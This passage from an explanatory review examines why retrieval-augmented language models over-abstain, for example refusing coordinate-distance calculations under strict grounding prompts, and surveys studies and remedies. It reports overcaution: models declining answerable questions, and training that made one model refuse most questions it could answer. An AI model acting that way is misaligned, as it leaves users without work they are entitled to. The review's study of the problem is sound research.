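With no facts supplied, the strict prompt cut the score by a factor of more than eight, and a reworded strict prompt cut it further, to 0.019. Models evidently follow a grounding instruction, but this result is not evidence of over-abstention, because a model with nothing to answer from should decline. Canedo warns that the figure applies to a test with an empty context, not to a working system. The two prompts also differed in more than the restriction. Canedo calls the freer one permissive, but he later explains that its score of 0.299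 came from a plain request to answer "to the best of your knowledge", not from the permissive prompt he used in the other two rows.

Developers have more reason to care about the bottom row, where the right facts are present. Canedo made that comparison but concluded that he could not measure how much the strict prompt hurt performance. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while the permissive one accepted ordinary prose. His scoring program looked for that line and, as a fallback, read the whole reply if the line was missing. The strict prompt lowered F1 by 0.045 with the fallback on and raised it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same replies. Without the fallback, the program could not score 76 of the replies, all of them to the permissive prompt.

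Fairer scoring alone would not settle the question, because the supplied facts did not include the full answer to 33 of the 125 questions, and some low scores under the strict prompt may reflect correct refusals. Canedo proposes asking for the same format in both prompts, so that they differ only in the restriction to the supplied facts.

His results do show that models can still make some inferences under the strict prompt. On questions that required following two links between facts, the models scored 0.567 with the correct facts and 0.046 with none. Following links takes more than copying a sentence, although it is not arithmetic.

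### Small changes of wording

*PrismRAG* (2025), a study of factual accuracy in RAG, has a cleaner comparison. It tested four versions of a prompt, one of which made replying "I don't know" an explicit step in the model's reasoning. The original prompt already contained a similar instruction, but adding the step raised unanswered questions from 11.7% to 21.4%. Right answers fell from 69.9% to 63.2% and wrong ones from 18.4% to 15.5%, so the change lost more than two right answers for each wrong one it avoided.

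The position of an instruction can also matter. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested three models on questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image, keeping the images and questions fixed. Instructions about missing evidence affected refusals much more than an instruction about safety. Moving an instruction within the prompt could reverse its effect in particular models. There were also many changes on individual questions that the overall refusal rates didn't show. Test results for one wording and position may therefore not hold for another.

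Evidence from complete systems is harder to interpret. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared ways of answering questions about Korean policy reports. A basic RAG system refused the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. A question counted as answerable if the whole collection of 245 reports contained the answer, so the model was right to decline when the search missed the relevant passage. The systems also differed in how they searched and how many models they used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

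Restrictive wording does not always stop a model from calculating. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to solve maths problems "strictly based on the information provided", without additional assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B still answered 94.3% of the answerable problems correctly in the easier of two test sets, so it declined at most 5.7% of them.

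That wording is close to MapEval's, with two differences that could matter. It does not bar "external knowledge", and a maths problem makes it obvious that the user wants a calculation. Telling a model to use only the supplied information therefore seems insufficient on its own to explain Gemini's refusal. A more plausible cause is an explicit ban on outside knowledge, combined with the need for a formula and a radius that the context lacks.

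### Directions, restaurants and a museum visit

Dihan and colleagues used the same restrictive sentence in their other printed text examples, which helps separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the task. In the Helsinki direction question, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly chose west. Three models chose north, including the two that had declined to calculate a distance. One of the three described the longitudes as "almost same", but according to the coordinates, the museum is about 3.1 km west and 1.5 km north of the station.

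Another question asks how many restaurants near St. Lawrence Market are open on Monday. The printed opening hours show five open and one closed. GPT-4o named two restaurants, and the other replies gave three, four and one. The reply that gave three also said the rest were closed or had no Monday hours listed, although the context listed Monday opening hours for two of them.

In a third example, a visitor to New York wants three hours in the Metropolitan Museum of Art on a Monday, then coffee and a walk. The context gives the museum's closing time as 5 pm. Only one of the four schedules has the visitor leaving by then, and no model chose it. Claude gave the correct closing time and then concluded that "visiting from 3:00 PM to 6:00 PM is possible".

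None of these 12 replies was a refusal, and 11 were wrong. The models had the same instruction as in the distance question, so the instruction alone can't explain the two refusals. Unlike the other questions, the distance question needs a formula from outside the context. It also needs much more arithmetic, and the examples can't show which difference mattered.

Single replies are weak evidence. Dihan and colleagues chose which examples to print and included only one reply from each model, and a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. A model that declined half of all such questions at random would still answer three in a row one time in eight. The full scores are stronger evidence. Claude answered 22 of the 24 direction questions correctly, so it declined at most two. Gemma 2 27B, a larger version of the Gemma model in the examples, got only four right, so it may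 have declined as many as 20.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong, but the model may then say it to questions it could have answered. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured this side effect as

over-refusal rate = known questions declined / all known questions

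A "known" question is one that the model could usually answer correctly without any documents. Whether declining such a question counts as over-abstention depends on what the context allows. If all the documents are irrelevant and the prompt restricts the model to them, the model should decline even a known question.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and gave it ten documents with each question. One method, R-tuning, finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Another, in-context fine-tuning, includes documents in the training examples. When all of those documents were irrelevant, the researchers trained the model to answer the questions it knew and decline the rest, and when some supported the answer, they trained it to always answer.

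| Training | Known questions declined, ten irrelevant documents | Known questions declined, one supporting document | Right answers, one supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 6.6% | 79.3% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents only | 27.0% | 17.1% | 64.3% |
| In-context, supporting documents only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| In-context, both kinds together | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
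| In-context, second and fourth methods mixed | 2.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% |

(The last row combines training examples from the irrelevant-only method and the both-kinds method.)

The columns for one supporting document matter most here, because the context then contained the answer. The untrained model declined no questions. After R-tuning it declined 7.0% of all questions, whether or not it had known the answer beforehand, and after in-context training with irrelevant documents it declined 23.0%. All of these refusals were over-abstentions. Each right-answer figure is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. Zhou and colleagues report higher overall accuracies of 83.0% and 78.7% for the two training methods, because they also give credit for declining questions whose answers the model had not known beforehand, even when a supporting document was present.

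They conclude that the trained models tended to refuse questions whose answers they did not already know and to ignore the helpful document. Such a model might decline to calculate any distance it could not recall, even when given the coordinates. This is a guess, since the researchers used simple factual questions to keep reasoning out of the test.

The other in-context methods prevented over-abstention largely by making abstention rare. When given only irrelevant documents, the model trained on the mixture declined to answer just 8.6% of the questions whose answers it did not know.

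### Rewards for answering and for abstaining

Training on answerable and unanswerable questions together can work better, depending on the reward. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a model some questions with the supporting passages and others with those passages removed. A reply earned 0.5 points for the right format and 1 point for correctly judging whether the evidence was sufficient. Replies to answerable questions could earn more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. Declining an answerable question in the right format therefore earned 0.5 points, while answering it badly in that format earned at least 1.5.

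The researchers tested the method on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. For unanswerable questions, a response is correct if it indicates that the evidence is insufficient.

| Model and test | Answerable, before | Answerable, after | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after |
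|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.83 | 74.25 | 42.23 | 74.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.53 | 91.55 | 60.78 | 66.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.58 | 70.08 | 30.68 | 74.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.36 | 88.85 | 89.22 | 44.61 |

After training, Qwen gave 55 fewer right answers out of 1,200 on QASPER and six more out of 296 on HotpotQA. The scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers, so some of the drop on QASPER may come from errors rather than refusals. Training reduced excessive caution most clearly for Llama on HotpotQA. Before training, Llama got most of the unanswerable questions right and most of the answerable ones wrong. After training, it got most of the answerable ones right but failed to flag insufficient evidence in more than half of the unanswerable ones.

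Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with an older method, TrustAlign, which teaches a model to prefer some replies over others. On HotpotQA, the trained model got 96.57% of the unanswerable questions right, but its score on the answerable ones fell from 89.53% before training to 11.49%. The researchers call this result overly conservative. Evidently, training can make a model refuse most of the questions it could answer, without any change in its ability to calculate.

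### One payphone problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, come closer to testing derivable answers, because many of their test questions are maths problems. They trained a model on a single problem that concerns the cost of a payphone call and gives the later rate per minute but not the initial one. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, prompted to answer if the question was answerable "from the given information" and otherwise to abstain. Over ten updates, the training moved the model's choice of words towards the teacher's, although the model itself was not given that prompt.

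The test had 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Version of the model | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Original with the abstention prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
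| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

After training on the payphone problem, the smaller model refused 11 answerable questions and gave 12 fewer right answers, but it correctly abstained about 158 more times. The larger Qwen3-8B refused nine answerable questions and gave ten fewer right answers. These losses are small, but they depend on the training problem. Training on two other unanswerable problems raised the smaller model's false refusals to 6.5% and 6.8%. Training on a version of the payphone problem that included the missing rate caused no false refusals, but it didn't improve abstention either.

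The prompt alone produced most of the improvement in abstention and only two false refusals. This is further evidence that telling a model to rely on the given information does not necessarily stop it from calculating. Li and Gu note that longer training gradually increased false refusals on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a gap in the question. A missing formula could also cause false refusals on distance questions, though they did not test that.

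The effect of training can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Training may therefore cause refusals only when the prompt contains the right cue, and a grounding instruction could be one.

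These experiments show that training can produce refusals like those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 9B. None of them used either model, so they don't show that training caused those models' refusals.

### Whether weak arithmetic leads to refusals

Poor calculating ability does not appear to cause the refusals. If it did, weaker models should decline more of the problems they can't solve, but Li and Gu's smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, hardly ever declined. It answered 288 of the 340 answerable questions correctly, declined one, and got the other 51 wrong or did not finish them. With the abstention prompt, which explicitly permitted it to decline, it declined two and failed on 57.

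Weak arithmetic by itself seems to lead to wrong answers more than to refusals. In MapEval, the models mostly miscounted and misread directions instead of declining. In Itai and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no sign of declining reasoning questions more often than other questions.

It may still contribute when a model has learned to doubt its arithmetic, as Gemma's reply suggests.

### What the evidence supports for each remedy

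Each remedy below addresses a different possible cause of refusal. "Measured" in the table means researchers tested the remedy on answers the model must derive, not just on answers stated in a text.

| Remedy | Effect on the accuracy of derived answers | Effect on refusals to derive an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly permit calculation | Recommended, not measured | Recommended, not measured |
| Supply the formula and constants | Not measured | Not measured |
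| Add a calculator | Measured, large gains | Not measured separately |
| Ask for the inputs and working | Measured for linked facts, small losses | Not measured |
| Train on answerable and unanswerable questions | Measured, small losses in most tests | Measured on a mixed test, where refusals were already rare |

Google Cloud recommends permitting calculation when a prompt stops a model from doing basic arithmetic, but it gives no before-and-after results. Muhamed and colleagues included this permission in all their single-passage prompts, so their results don't measure its effect. GPT-4o still declined most of the answerable questions under that prompt, though few of them needed arithmetic. The permission is worth including because it takes only one sentence and removes a real ambiguity. A proper test would ask a model the same coordinate questions with and without that sentence.

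Including the haversine formula and the Earth's radius in the prompt would remove Gemini's stated reason for declining. It would also satisfy a developer who wants every outside fact to come from the prompt. MapEval doesn't test this, because it supplied the formula only as part of a working calculator. A formula would do little for a model that makes arithmetic mistakes, as GPT-4.1 did with the area of a polygon.

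**Adding a calculator** has the best evidence for improving accuracy, including on MapEval's distance questions, but the evidence that it reduces refusals is limited. The calculator cut Gemini's misses from 29 to 13, and any of these misses could have been refusals. If Gemini declined 13 or fewer questions at first, the calculator may not have prevented any refusals. A calculator is still the most direct remedy for a model that declines because its arithmetic is unreliable. A model that treats calculation as forbidden may also need permission to calculate.

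**Asking for the inputs and working** makes an answer easier to check but does not reliably make it more accurate. When Canedo told models to list their evidence before answering, they cited the supplied facts slightly more faithfully, but F1 fell by 0.021. Telling them to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions with two to four links. Those questions involved following facts; written steps may help more with arithmetic. In *PrismRAG*, simply asking the model to think before answering worked about as well as detailed steps, with 69.3% of answers right and 11.1% of questions unanswered.

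**Training on answerable and unanswerable questions.** Li and Gu's mixed training set, the closest test of this remedy on calculations, raised correct abstention by nearly 30 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and added only three false refusals. But the original model had declined none of the answerable questions, so the test could not show whether such training corrects a model that refuses too much. Llama's HotpotQA result suggests that it can, at least for questions that combine facts. Muhamed and colleagues also found that further preference training usually improved accuracy on answerable questions.

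Examples from the same task may not help much if the model can't do the task. Dihan and colleagues trained five small models on 97 MapEval questions and tested them on the other 203. Two of the models got worse, and the best gained 4.4 percentage points.

Some methods work without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues monitored a model's internal activity for signs that a maths problem was unanswerable, then steered it towards abstaining. For Qwen3-14B, correct abstention on the harder problems rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. The method is meant for models that fail to abstain when they should, and it is relevant here mainly because it did little harm to calculation. Zhou and colleagues reduced over-refusal by letting a model fall back on what it already knew when the documents were unhelpful, but an instruction to use only the supplied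 context would forbid this.

A developer can also correct a model's errors about what it can do. In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for software that analyses recordings of brain activity. Telling the model the capabilities and limits of the equipment and software cut its rejection of feasible requests from 27.8% to 8.3%. The test used only 36 questions and two models, and the researchers work for the company that makes the product. The software, not the model, did the calculations, so the result does not show that a similar description would stop a model from saying "I can't perform calculations". But if a system has a calculator, its developers could easily test the effect of telling the model so.
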